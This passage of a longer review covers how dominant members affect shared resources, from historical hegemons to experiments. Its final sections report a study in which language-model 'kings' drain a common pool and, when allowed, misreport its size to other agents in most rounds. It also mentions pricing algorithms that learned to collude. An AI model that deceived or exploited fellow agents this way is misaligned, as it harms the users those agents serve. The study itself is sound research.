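Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid more cleverly or make better use of what they buy. The envy test can detect the first advantage but not the second. If Omar's agent pays 60 credits for a slot it could have had for 35, he may prefer Nadia's purchases and leftover credits to his own, and the division then fails the test. But if all four buy 25 million tokens at the same price and Nadia's agent gets twice as much work out of each token, the division passes. Nobody envies her tokens because everyone has the same number, even though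 she ends up with twice as much finished work.

Equal budgets didn't stop the stronger model from getting better prices in Project Deal. An auction with open bids and a single price for all would leave less room for persuasion than that experiment's private bargaining, so it might reduce the stronger model's advantage. It wouldn't help people without an agent, and Tomašev and colleagues say other measures would have to cover them. Budgets also stay equal only if richer users can't buy more of the currency with ordinary money. A fair division may also reduce the total benefit, which economists call the "price of fairness".

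### Several authorities or one

Auctions and contracts still need somebody to enforce them. Hobbes wanted a single sovereign to do this, but Baronchelli (November 2026) prefers to divide enforcement among several institutions with different powers, as markets do.

Baronchelli starts from Hobbes's idea that a person who authorises a representative is bound by what the representative agrees to. By the same reasoning, users are bound by the deals they authorise their agents to make. But when thousands of agents deal with one another, they also settle on going prices and standard terms that no user authorised. Baronchelli cites experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. No single deal or agent is clearly at fault in such a case, so inspecting agents one by one won't solve the problem. He asks whether someone harmed by the combined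 result can reach an authority with the power to put it right.

He expects that, without deliberate design, a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly but nobody will be able to settle disputes across platforms. If Omar's and Nadia's agents ran on different platforms, Omar might have nowhere to complain even if each platform enforced its own rules perfectly. Dividing power between institutions would also make it harder for one dominant agent, or its owner, to capture all of them.

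Hobbes would have objected to separate institutions. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* recounts that he compared corporations exercising independent judgment within a state to worms in a man's entrails. Separate institutions can disagree about who is responsible or block one another, and a well-equipped agent can exploit the gaps between them better than a weak one can. Like Hendrycks's coalition, they also can't restrain a platform that outmatches them all.

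Speed is another difficulty. Baronchelli notes that in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, American markets plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Institutions that had to agree before acting could easily respond too late. At least one of them would need the power to halt trading without the others' consent, which would give it some of the sovereign authority that Baronchelli wants to divide.

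## What the historical cases show

Historical cases lack the baseline of equals that an experiment would have, because we can't observe, for example, the nineteenth century without Britain. But some cases come close to isolating a condition that the theories depend on. Olson's argument implies that a strong state pays for a shared benefit when it gains by doing so. The theory of predation implies that a strong state takes most from partners that can't leave and whose output it has little stake in. Under hegemonic stability theory, trade should open up under a hegemon and close again as the hegemon declines.

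### A provider that lost by providing

Parliament ended the British slave trade with two acts in 1806 and 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died, mainly of disease. By comparison, rich countries' aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23% of national product from 1975 to 1996.

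| Source of loss | Share of British national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

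These items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out of their total to avoid counting some goods twice.

Britain lost far more by giving up slave-based business while its competitors carried on than it lost through the campaign against the slave trade itself. British ships had carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, so much of what Britain gave up was income from its own predation.

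Other countries took advantage of British abolition. Slave traders switched to the flags of countries whose ships the Royal Navy couldn't search. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop traders from using its flag. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production fell by nearly 25% in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210% in competing slave economies. Britain's share of world sugar production dropped from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850.

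Olson's calculation can't explain why Britain kept up its campaign against the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape looked for material benefits and found hardly any. The hoped-for trade with Africa in other goods didn't appear, and the new naval bases in West Africa were too far from the main sea routes to be much use for anything else. Cutting off competitors' supply of slaves might have helped British planters, but by the late 1830s it would also have raised prices for most Britons. Kaufmann and Pape instead credit domestic politics. Protestants outside the established church formed the core of the antislavery movement. They saw the slave trade as part of a wider corruption in English society, and at several points a mainstream faction needed their support. A dominant state's inclinations can therefore override its material stake.

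Britain's anti-slavery patrols achieved less than their fame suggests. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, and at their peak they occupied over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. Slave ships carried around 525,000 people a decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, or about 2.1 million in total. The number freed over the whole campaign equals about 7% of that total.

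The large drop in the slave trade came when Brazil, the biggest remaining market, outlawed it in 1850. Britain had fought a short war against Brazil that year, and Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80% of the trade's elimination to direct British efforts, including coercion like this. If they are right, Britain provided this benefit mainly by forcing other governments to contribute. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberals should use force sparingly and look harder for alternatives.

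### British free trade and its limits

Britain opened its own market in the 1840s and signed a free-trade treaty with France in 1860. If its dominance held the trading system open, other countries' trade should have grown while Britain was far ahead and then shrunk or stalled as Germany and the United States caught up. Webb and Krasner give exports plus imports as a percentage of national output:

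| Country | 1840s | 1880s | Before the First World War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 26 | 49 | 52 |
| France | 18 | 29 | 54 |
| Germany | 13 | 34 | 38 |
| United States | 15 | 13 | 12 |

The first two columns fit the theory for the European countries, but the last one doesn't, because France's trade grew most when Britain's lead was shrinking. The American figures don't fit it in any column. The United States kept high tariffs throughout, and Britain had no practical way to make it lower them. The sources measure output differently from country to country, so the figures are safer to compare along a row than down a column. Steamships and railways would have increased trade even without a hegemon.

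Krasner found similar gaps in 1976. His theory fitted the opening of trade up to 1879, the partial closure that followed and the reopening after 1945. It didn't fit the renewed opening from 1900 to 1913, the closure between the world wars or the years after 1960.

### The slump without a stabilizer

Krasner's argument has trouble explaining the interwar years, which are Kindleberger's central case. By the 1920s the United States had a much larger economy than Britain, so if size were enough, trade should have stayed open. Kindleberger argued that Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy and the United States didn't want to. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930, when a stabilizer would have kept its market open. When a large Austrian bank failed in 1931, no lender lent enough to stop the panic from spreading to Germany and then Britain.

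So a group can contain an agent strong enough to provide a public good and still go without it. But American unwillingness doesn't explain the failure to act if that failure is the only evidence of it. Kindleberger's account needs a separate reason for the reluctance, such as that the United States, with its large and fairly closed economy, expected to lose little from trouble abroad.

Other economists explain the slump without appealing to a missing hegemon. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that the American central bank turned a recession into a depression by letting the money supply fall by about a third. On their account, better policy at home would have prevented most of the damage. In *Golden Fetters* (1992), Barry Eichengreen blamed the gold standard, under which governments had to defend a fixed price of gold when their economies needed lower interest rates. Britain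 left gold in 1931 and began to recover well before France, which stayed on it until 1936. Eichengreen also argued that the gold standard worked before 1914 because central banks cooperated, not because Britain ran it alone.

Countries that abandoned gold recovered without a stabilizer, and the timing of their recoveries is good evidence against the strong claim that only a stabilizer could have helped. But it doesn't refute Kindleberger's narrower point that a large enough loan might have contained the panic of 1931.

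### American provision after 1945

After the Second World War, the United States took on much of the role it had refused. At Bretton Woods in 1944, the Allied governments agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and to peg their currencies to the dollar, which foreign governments could convert into gold. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave western Europe more than $12 billion, according to Lumen Learning's *The Marshall Plan and Molotov Plan*.

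Marshall Plan aid seems to have worked. Eichengreen and Uzan, in *The Marshall Plan*, found that countries that received a lot of it recovered significantly faster than other industrial countries. Extra investment, imports and repairs to infrastructure explained little of the difference. The aid mattered mainly because it helped governments restore financial stability and free up production and prices, which they might have found too painful to do without American money.

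The weaker countries gained ground on the provider, the United States. A hegemon that cared only about its lead would have resisted this. In Webb and Krasner's figures, American output per head was 257% of West Germany's in 1953 and 144% in 1970. Over the same period, it fell from 929% of Japan's to 175%.

Webb and Krasner attribute American tolerance of European and Japanese departures from free trade to the rivalry with the Soviet Union. Richer allies made the American side stronger, so the United States gave up income to help them grow. Over the same period, it also gave up income to hold back the Soviet bloc by restricting trade with it, even though this hurt American exporters and caused quarrels with its allies.

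This contrast is better evidence than a comparison between centuries, because the same state had the same capability at the same time. The cases differed in whether the partner's growth helped or threatened that state. The United States had something like an encompassing interest in its allies, although that interest came from a common enemy and not from a share in their income.

The United States also pressured its allies and benefited from the public goods it provided. Keohane described Britain's dependence on American finance, which left it little choice about the terms. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) calls the Cold War United States a benevolent hegemon towards its close allies, but mentions that it played "hardball" when Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 and when it stopped converting dollars into gold in 1971. The dollar's role brought the United States benefits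 as well as burdens. As Webb and Krasner point out, only it could borrow large sums abroad in its own currency.

### American decline as a test

Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all thought that the United States had lost its dominance by the mid-1970s and expected instability and closure to follow. About fifteen years later, Webb and Krasner checked this prediction. They compiled six measures of American power, including the country's share of output, trade, investment and monetary reserves. They then compared how these measures changed with trends in trade, capital flows and government policy, without using a statistical model.

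| Measure, in per cent | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share of industrial countries' output | 53.4 | 40.4 | 38.9 | 39.8 |
| US share of world trade | 26.8 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| US share of world monetary reserves | 32.3 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 14.0 |
| Trade relative to output, United States | 9.5 | 11.2 | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| Trade relative to output, West Germany | 44.0 | 40.1 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
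| Trade relative to output, France | 27.9 | 32.2 | 44.3 | 41.6 |

American power fell until about 1970 and then mostly levelled off. The output figure for 1960 uses market exchange rates and the later ones use purchasing power, which probably exaggerates the first drop. Trade grew faster than output throughout. International bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985, not adjusted for inflation. Governments relaxed their controls on capital, and in the late 1970s they agreed on the last of the tariff cuts that left tariffs among industrial countries almost irrelevant.

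Some evidence pointed the other way. After 1970, growth was slower, exchange rates were less stable, and quotas and other non-tariff barriers spread. The share of American manufactured imports under such restrictions rose from 6% in 1980 to 13% in 1983. Nobody had comparable figures for the 1950s and 1960s, so Webb and Krasner couldn't tell whether overall protection had increased. American decline contributed directly to the oil shock of 1973. Arab exporters had tried to cut supplies after the 1967 war and failed because the United States had oil to spare, but by 1973 it no longer did.

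Webb and Krasner concluded that if stability requires a hegemon and the United States had ceased to be one, the world economy had "performed too well, and remained too open". They considered several ways to rescue the theory. One is that the United States was still a hegemon, with an economy almost twice the size of the Soviet Union's in 1984. Another is that trade closes only some time after a hegemon declines, though nobody had worked out how long the lag should be. Both are possible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can extend the hegemony or the lag for as long as trade stays open.

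Kindleberger's version fares somewhat better, because he cared most about crises. In the early 1980s the United States kept its market open and provided emergency finance to indebted poor countries, as he thought a stabilizer should. Webb and Krasner put most weight on security. The countries that opened their economies to one another were military allies, so they had little reason to fear each other's gains.

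Edward Mansfield later tested the theory statistically in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade* (1992). He found that world trade was highest when power was either highly concentrated or widely spread, and lowest in between. This agrees with Krasner's view that many small states can also sustain open trade. It also means a hegemon's decline could first reduce trade and later increase it.

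### Partners that could not leave

In 478 BC, Athens and other Greek cities formed the Delian League to fight the Persian Empire. Members contributed either ships or money, and kept the money on the island of Delos. The historian Thucydides reports that many preferred to pay so that their citizens could stay at home. Their money built up the Athenian fleet while their own forces weakened, so when they later tried to leave, they could do little to resist. In 454 BC the Athenians moved the treasury to Athens. They dedicated a sixtieth of the allies' payments to the goddess Athena, and their critics accused them of decorating the city with the allies' money.

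The Delian League first provided a real public good, protection against Persia. It became extractive without anyone having to change the arrangement, because the way the allies contributed left them unable to leave. Walt counts Athens among the early predatory hegemons and cites the Athenian leader Pericles, who called its rule a "tyranny". But the allies may still have benefited from safer seas, and the surviving evidence doesn't show whether they gained or lost overall.

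A strong state can also try to trap its partners through trade alone, as the economist Albert Hirschman described in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His argument rests on the same lopsided dependence that Krasner later counted among a large trader's advantages. His main example was Nazi Germany, which in the 1930s bought heavily from countries in south-eastern Europe through bilateral accounts. The sellers could generally spend the proceeds only on German goods.

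In *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, Ritschl (2001) checked this account against archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances for 1938–40. He found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe depended on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and after adjustment the regional pattern of German trade looked much as it had in 1913. The pattern also seems older than the Nazi regime in Hirschman's own figures. On his index of preference for small trading partners, Weimar Germany already scored 158 for exports in 1925, against 114 for Britain.

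Ritschl found that German exploitation generally began with military occupation, and was then massive. This is close to a before-and-after test of whether being able to exit protects weaker countries. Germany gained little from its market power while the smaller countries still had their own governments and armies, but it could take what it wanted once its troops had removed that protection. The test isn't clean, because a state at war also needs more resources and cares less about the future. Still, it is evidence against the idea that economic dependence alone lets the stronger side take a partner's wealth.

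### Who subsidised whom in the Soviet bloc?

After 1945 the Soviet Union dominated its neighbours in eastern Europe about as completely as a state can without annexing them. At first it took a great deal from them. *Russia*, Cliff's Marxist critique of the Soviet system, cites a study that put the total for 1945–56 at about $20 billion. East Germany lost $15 billion of this, Poland and Romania $2 billion each, and Hungary $1 billion. The Soviet Union did this partly by paying low prices for the satellites' exports and charging high prices for its own goods.

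Of these 20 billion, 18 billion came from countries that had fought against the Soviet Union in the war and owed it reparations. Whether that part counts as predation depends on how much compensation they fairly owed. The 2 billion from Poland is the clearer case of predation, because Poland had fought on the same side as the Soviet Union.

By the 1970s the flow may have reversed. Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous (1983) compared prices within the bloc with prices on world markets. The Soviet Union sold its satellites oil and raw materials for less than it could have earned in the West, and in return took machinery that the West would have bought only at a steep discount. Marrese and Vanous called the difference an implicit subsidy, estimated it at $5.3 billion to $6.3 billion a year for 1974–78, and saw it as payment for military and political loyalty.

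Other economists accepted that prices differed but doubted that the gap was a subsidy. The bloc resembled a customs union, whose members trade mostly with one another behind a common barrier. Such a barrier makes poor machinery expensive and oil relatively cheap for every member, whether or not Moscow intends a subsidy. If Hungary and Poland also charged each other little for raw materials and a lot for machinery, the barrier would explain the pattern, but a subsidy would be more plausible if the pattern appeared only in Soviet trade.

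Part of the dispute comes from the choice of baseline. A declassified CIA analysis noted that when oil prices soared in the 1970s, Moscow changed the bloc's pricing rules and drew a growing net flow of resources out of eastern Europe. But Moscow could have taken more. It sold its oil well below the world price and let its satellites run large trade deficits and pay with shoddy goods.

In an invented example, the world price of a barrel of oil rises from 3 to 12 and the Soviet price from 3 to 7. Moscow is squeezing the satellite if the benchmark is the old price, which was 4 lower, and subsidising it if the benchmark is the world price, which is 5 higher. A third benchmark is how rich the satellite would be if it had been free to choose its own economic system and trade with the West. By that standard it could be losing heavily even while it received cheap oil, though price data can't show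 how much. A dominant state can lose money on its weaker partners while the partners lose even more, if it pays to preserve an arrangement that makes both poorer.

### Has the United States turned from provider to extractor?

In April 2025 Stephen Miran, then chairman of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, restated Olson's complaint for the American government. In *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks* (2025), he argued that the United States supplies two global public goods, a security umbrella and the dollar as the world's reserve currency. In his account, foreign demand for dollars keeps the currency too strong, which makes American factories uncompetitive. He wanted other countries to share the burden, and suggested that they accept American tariffs without retaliating, open their markets, spend more on defence and buy more military equipment from the United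 States, build factories there, or "simply write checks" to the Treasury.

The principle is reasonable. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, cost-sharing can bring a group closer to its best result. But charging countries fairly requires estimates of what the goods are worth and what each country owes, and Miran gave none. He acknowledged that demand for dollars had kept American borrowing rates low, which is a private benefit to the United States as the provider. Tariffs would share the burden only if the revenue financed the public goods. Miran said at one point that it would, but at another that it would pay for American tax cuts and deficit reduction.

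Walt (2026) argues that American policy in Donald Trump's second term is predatory. All great powers bargain hard with rivals, but he defines a predatory hegemon as one that also bargains hard with its allies and wants to gain more than its partner from every deal. It would prefer a deal in which it gained 5 and its partner lost 5 to one in which it gained 10 and its partner gained 20. Olson's stationary bandit, which cares only about its own gain, would choose the second deal, so Walt's predator is worse for the group than a purely selfish hegemon.

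Much of Walt's evidence is about links between protection and trade. In July 2025, he writes, European Union leaders accepted a one-sided trade deal, hoping to keep American support for Ukraine. Japan and South Korea pledged large investments in return for lower tariffs. Stronger or more defiant countries gave less. A 40% tariff failed to make Brazil pardon its former president, and the United States suspended its trade war with China, which controls the refined rare-earth elements that American industry needs. Walt chose these examples to make a case, but they fit the pattern that the exit condition predicts.

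Miran and Walt also disagree about who pays the tariffs. Miran says that countries with large trade surpluses bear much of the burden because they can't replace the United States as a customer. Walt says that American buyers mostly pay. In the earlier grain example, each side bore half. The split depends on how easily each side can find other trading partners, so it may well differ by country and change as exporters find new markets.

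Walt expects predation to defeat itself for the same reason. Canada plans to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, and the European Union has signed trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur. China's share of world goods exports is now about 15%, compared with 8% for the United States. One-sided deals with dozens of countries are also hard to police. For instance, China never bought all the American goods it had promised to buy in 2020.

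These early signs of exit don't prove that the strategy will fail. Governments can sign a trade agreement much faster than firms can move their supply chains, and Walt himself doesn't expect a vast coalition against the United States. Toro Hardy, replying to Walt, accepts his description of American conduct but doubts that "hegemony" is the right word for it. The objection is reasonable if hegemony means leadership that others at least partly accept, as the Italian theorist Antonio Gramsci used the word. A state that relies on threats alone may still be dominant, but it has fewer other ways to win cooperation when the threats stop working.

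### How far so few cases can go

Hegemonic stability theory rests largely on two modern hegemons, and they aren't independent observations. The United States rose as Britain declined, so the same shift in power ends one case and begins the other. The Americans who planned the postwar order had also lived through the Depression, and their behaviour after 1945 was partly an attempt to avoid another. Treating the interwar and postwar periods as separate tests therefore counts some of the same evidence twice. Sixty years of annual trade figures don't solve this, because they still cover only one rise and one decline.

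A few cases can disprove a claim that something always or never happens. Britain's campaign against the slave trade shows that a dominant state can provide public goods at a loss. The United States in 1930 shows that a state able to provide them may refuse, and its relative decline up to 1970 shows that trade can stay open when a hegemon weakens. These cases don't show how often dominant states provide public goods, or how likely the next one is to do so.

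The same dominant power can also help some groups while harming others. The United States helped its allies grow during the Cold War while trying to slow the Soviet bloc. Britain hunted slave ships while it extracted wealth from its colonies. Even under its 1833 emancipation act, Parliament compensated slave owners and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

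## The same power game with people and with language models

Laboratory experiments can compare the same kind of group with and without a dominant member, a comparison that isn't possible with historical cases. *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) made this comparison with 280 students at two American universities, who played in anonymous groups of four. Each group played a single game once. In 2026 a researcher had language models play twelve rounds under nearly the same rules. In both experiments the rules alone put one player above the others, so both are about positional power.

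### Students as bosses and kings

The group starts with a common pool of $120. Each player may take up to $30, in steps of $3, but only a third of what a player takes reaches that player's pocket. The four players split whatever stays in the pool equally. Someone who takes z dollars therefore earns

z/3 + (what remains in the pool)/4

A player who takes $3 from the pool keeps $1 and loses 75 cents from their own share of the pool, for a net gain of 25 cents. The other three players lose 75 cents each. Each player earns $30 if nobody takes anything and $10 if everyone takes the maximum.

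In the first game, four equal "citizens" choose at the same time how much to take from a shared pool. In the second, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what three "workers" took, but has the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" chooses last and may take everything that three "peasants" left. Each game also has a public-good version, for six games in all. In these versions, players start with $10 of their own, and any money they put into a shared fund triples. Putting $1 into the fund has the same effect on earnings as leaving $3 in the pool. The king may take what the peasants put in.

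Purely selfish citizens would have earned $40 as a group, and real groups earned well above that. A boss made no significant difference to earnings from the common pool (p = 0.71), though with eight or nine groups per game, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. A king made a large difference. Based on the averages Cox and colleagues report, groups with a king earned about $55 out of a possible $120, with about $22 going to the king and about $11 to each peasant.

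The peasants caused part of this loss themselves. On average, each left only $13.41 of the $30 they could have taken, significantly less than citizens did, presumably because they expected the king to take the rest. The average king did take most of it, about $48 of the roughly $70 that remained. Leaving the other $22 lowered his earnings by less than $2 and gave each peasant more than $5. Peasants who left more weren't treated better, either. Once Cox and colleagues allowed for the type of game, what the first three players left had no significant effect on what the last one did.

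Kings behaved quite differently in the public-good version, taking only $0.63 from the fund on average when they could have emptied it. A selfish king would treat the two versions alike, since the possible earnings are identical. Cox and colleagues explain the difference by reciprocity. Peasants who put their own money into a fund have done the king a favour, while peasants who take from a common pool have left him less than he would otherwise have had. The result surprised them enough that they doubled the number of groups in both king games, to nineteen each. The difference in group earnings between the two games was significant at p = 0.04, but this somewhat overstates the evidence because they added groups after a first look at the data.

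If the reciprocity explanation is right, a dominant person is most dangerous to a resource that nobody in the group created, such as the token budget that Nadia's group shares.

### Advantages that help a group cooperate

Other kinds of inequality do less damage, and some can help. *Social Dilemmas among Unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) models people who differ in how much money they start with, how much their contributions are worth to others and how much they benefit from the public good. According to Nature Asia's summary, extreme inequality prevents cooperation. But if some people are more productive than others, cooperation may require some inequality in starting money, with more of it going to the productive.

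An invented example shows how this can happen. Two players contribute to a pot and split it equally. The stronger player's money grows by 80% in the pot and the weaker player's by 20%. For each unit contributed, the stronger player gets back 0.9 and loses 0.1, while the weaker player gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4. They play repeatedly, each round matters 40% as much as the one before, and each player stops contributing for good if the other does. A player then does best to contribute as long as the loss from doing so is no more than 40% of what they gain from the other's contribution.

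| Starting money (stronger, weaker) | Stronger player's loss, and the most it will accept | Weaker player's loss, and the most it will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 5, up to 12 | 20, up to 18 | The weaker player stops |
| 60, 40 | 6, up to 9.6 | 16, up to 21.6 | Both contribute |
| 90, 10 | 9, up to 2.4 | 4, up to 32.4 | The stronger player stops |

In the middle row, each player ends the round with 78. The stronger player's larger budget makes cooperation possible without making that player richer than the other. In the last row, the weaker player has so little to offer that the stronger one loses little by refusing to cooperate. Hauser and colleagues supported their model with an online experiment on pairs of people, so the evidence for larger groups comes mainly from the model.

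An advantage in punishing free-riders has a different effect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in 1997 that punishment by a few very powerful actors can be enough to establish a pattern of behaviour. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010), which quotes him, tested unequal punishing power in a public-good experiment. When average punishing power was the same, groups in which some members could punish more effectively were as cooperative and efficient as groups of equals. The strong punishers contributed about as much as the others, but they punished more and earned more.

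Two other experiments give less reason to expect strong members to be good enforcers. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, describe an earlier study of unequal pairs in which victims could retaliate. In that study, punishment did not increase cooperation, and the weaker players retaliated more. *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* tested Olson's privileged groups, in which some members gain by supplying the good whatever the others do. These groups were worse than ordinary ones at using punishment to raise everyone's contributions, and they targeted the worst free-riders less accurately. Having a member who provides the good anyway may make it harder to get the others to contribute.

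A king keeps part of what he takes, so he is more dangerous than a strong punisher or than the elected managers in Seyedin and colleagues' experiment.

### Twelve rounds with language models

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, turned the common-pool games into a simulation called SovSim and ran it with eleven language models. Four copies of the same model share the pool, with the same limits on taking and the same payoff formula in every round. At the end of a round, whatever remains doubles, up to the original $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. With R for what remains, the next round's pool is

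min(120, 2R) if R ≥ 12, and 0 otherwise

The group can thus take $60 a round ($15 each) from a full pool, and the pool will be full again the next round. Borah also added a fourth game, in which the king announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose. The peasants see only his announcement, and he may lie.

Borah's main measure is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the pool lasts all twelve rounds. The rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with four equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could misreport the pool. The table gives the number of surviving runs, along with averages across the eleven models. The equality measure is 1 when all four agents earn the same and falls towards 0 as earnings become more unequal.

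| Game | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Group's earnings | Equality of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 52 of 55 | $894 | 1.00 |
| Boss | 36 of 55 | $712 | 0.95 |
| King | 15 of 55 | $340 | 0.85 |
| King who may misreport | 7 of 55 | $249 | 0.71 |

Total earnings and their division got worse together. Even the groups of equals earned much less than the $1,440 a group would earn by taking nothing for twelve rounds. Most models settled on taking $15 each per round and then took the maximum in the last round, which brings the group $920. Borah also reports an "efficiency" score, but it rewards a group for taking $60 a round, not for earning the most. Among equals, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and GPT-5 scored 1.00, although GPT-4o's groups earned more ($1,052 versus $925).

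GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash survived every run with an ordinary king. GPT-4o's king took about $15 a round until the last round, when it took about $75. In one run it took nothing in the first round. Gemini 3.1 Flash's king was even more restrained, taking more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in only one round out of twelve, while its peasants took more than theirs in every round. This is much how Olson expected large and small members to behave. DeepSeek-V3.2 survived three runs out of five with a king, and o3 survived two. The other seven models never survived.

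### GPT-5 under a boss and under a king

GPT-5's groups earned $925 among equals, $942 with a boss and $185 with a king. With a king, the groups collapsed in every run, after 3.8 rounds on average.

With a boss, the workers took about $9 each and the boss about $30. That totals $57, so the pool was full again in the next round. The boss earned $25.75 a round and each worker $18.75, compared with $20 for an equal who takes $15. The group as a whole therefore earned slightly more under a boss, but its weaker members earned slightly less. This was small-scale predation by the definition used here, and a researcher looking only at survival or total earnings would have missed it.

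The collapse with a king doesn't seem to have happened because he took too much. In the first round GPT-5's king took about $26, less than the boss usually did, while the peasants took about $47 between them, compared with about $27 for the workers. Over whole games the boss and the king took almost the same average share of what was left to them, 37.3% and 37.5%, though the king's figure varied a lot from run to run.

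GPT-5's peasants wrote that taking the maximum was the safest choice, because the king might leave them nothing. Workers could safely take less, because their boss could never take more than $30. Peasants had no such assurance about a king, and by taking so much out of fear, they caused much of the damage they feared he would do. The students who played as peasants had reacted in the same direction.

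This suggests that a limit on a dominant agent also works by changing what the other agents expect. For the six models Borah analysed in most detail, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. Of 30 pairs of runs matched by random seed, the pool lasted longer with a boss in 22 and longer with a king in one. If Omar's agent knew that Nadia's could never use more than a third of the tokens, it would have less reason to grab its own share early in the night.

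### Why the collapse was not shrewd selfishness

A king who cared only about himself would have preserved the pool, like Olson's stationary bandit. If the peasants take nothing, a king who takes $60 of the $120 earns 60/3 + 60/4 = $35, and the pool is back at $120 in the next round. Taking everything earns him $40, but only once. Over twelve rounds, he can earn $35 eleven times and then $40 in the last round, for a total of $425. The peasants get $15 each in every round but the last.

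The argument also holds when the peasants take something. If they take $12 each, as the GPT-4o peasants usually did, $84 remains. The king can take $24 and earn $23 each round, or take all $84 and earn $28 once.

Many kings ruined themselves along with their subjects. In one run, GPT-4o-mini's peasants left $78 and its king took $72, having correctly calculated that this would earn it $25.50. The game then ended. The same model earned about $258 over the twelve rounds when it played as one of four equals. Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 27B emptied the pool in the first round of every run with a king.

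These models could answer the relevant questions when Borah asked them directly. Six of the models took a test on choosing between taking the maximum now and a sustainable strategy that earned more over several rounds, and all six got 92% to 96% right. GPT-4o-mini also scored 100% on a test of how much an agent can take without shrinking the pool. But when it played the king, it never applied this knowledge. It compared payoffs for the current round and picked a high one.

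Other models failed in other ways. The o3 and o4-mini peasants argued that the king would take whatever they left, so they should take the maximum. One o4-mini peasant reasoned backwards from the twelfth round that since everyone would grab what they could at the end, nobody had a reason to hold back earlier. The Llama 3.3 70B agents tried to be moderate but didn't cut back enough as the pool shrank. The peasants took $15 each and the king took $60, which left $15, and that grew to $30 for the second round. The peasants then took $9 each, which also sounded moderate but left $3 and finished the pool.

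As king, GPT-4o acted more like a shrewd, selfish player than the kings that destroyed their pools did. In the eleventh round it still wrote about keeping the pool healthy, but in the twelfth it wrote that there was no future left to protect and took five times as much. Two people who read samples of its reasoning as king classified 90% of them as concerned with the common good, but a selfish player who was planning ahead could have written most of them too.

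The prompts may have encouraged short-sighted play. As printed in Borah, they include the formula for "your payoff this month" but no instruction to care about the total over the year. They also include the rule that the pool doubles but omit the rule that it collapses below $12, so GPT-4o-mini's king had no way to predict that leaving $6 would end the game. It should still have calculated that $6 would grow only to $12. Stating the goal more clearly might save some of these pools, which would be easy to test.

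### Kings who lie

When kings could announce the size of the pool, they misreported it in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models. Most understated it, which would lead trusting peasants to take less and leave more for the king. GPT-4o-mini's king overstated it, in one run claiming $150 when there was $120. This is weaker evidence about the models' honesty than it seems, because the prompt told the king that its announcement didn't need to match the truth.

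Lying mostly affected how earnings were divided. For the same six models, the pool didn't run out significantly sooner than with an ordinary king, and total earnings weren't significantly lower. But equality fell significantly, and the king took a larger share of what remained. Some models' results changed much more than the average. GPT-4o went from five surviving runs to three, and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the most restrained of the ordinary kings, went from five to none.

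### People and models compared

In the first round, the average human king took about $48. That is between the $28.80 taken by o4-mini's king and the $60 taken by Llama's, and much more than the $17.40 taken by GPT-4o's. Borah found GPT-4o the closest to people, but compared it with a human figure of $18.16, which counts only what kings took beyond the first $30, the most that any other player could take.

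Even the corrected comparison means little. The students played only once, so a king who left money in the pool was giving it away, whereas the models had eleven more rounds in which a king might get it back. Still, in both experiments a king lowered total earnings, and a boss did less harm than a king.

The evidence from the models is also weaker than 55 runs per game would suggest. Borah ran each model five times per game, with settings that make its answers nearly deterministic. Gemini's five runs with an ordinary king all ended with the same total, as did Grok 4.1's, so five runs of either model provide little more evidence than one. When Borah allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's king lost one run in five, while GPT-4o-mini's still lost them all. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study and may plan further ahead.

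One of Borah's main statistics is also less informative than it seems. Across the eleven models, the more the dominant agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed, with a correlation of −0.86. Some of that correlation follows from the rules, since a king who takes everything ends the game at once.

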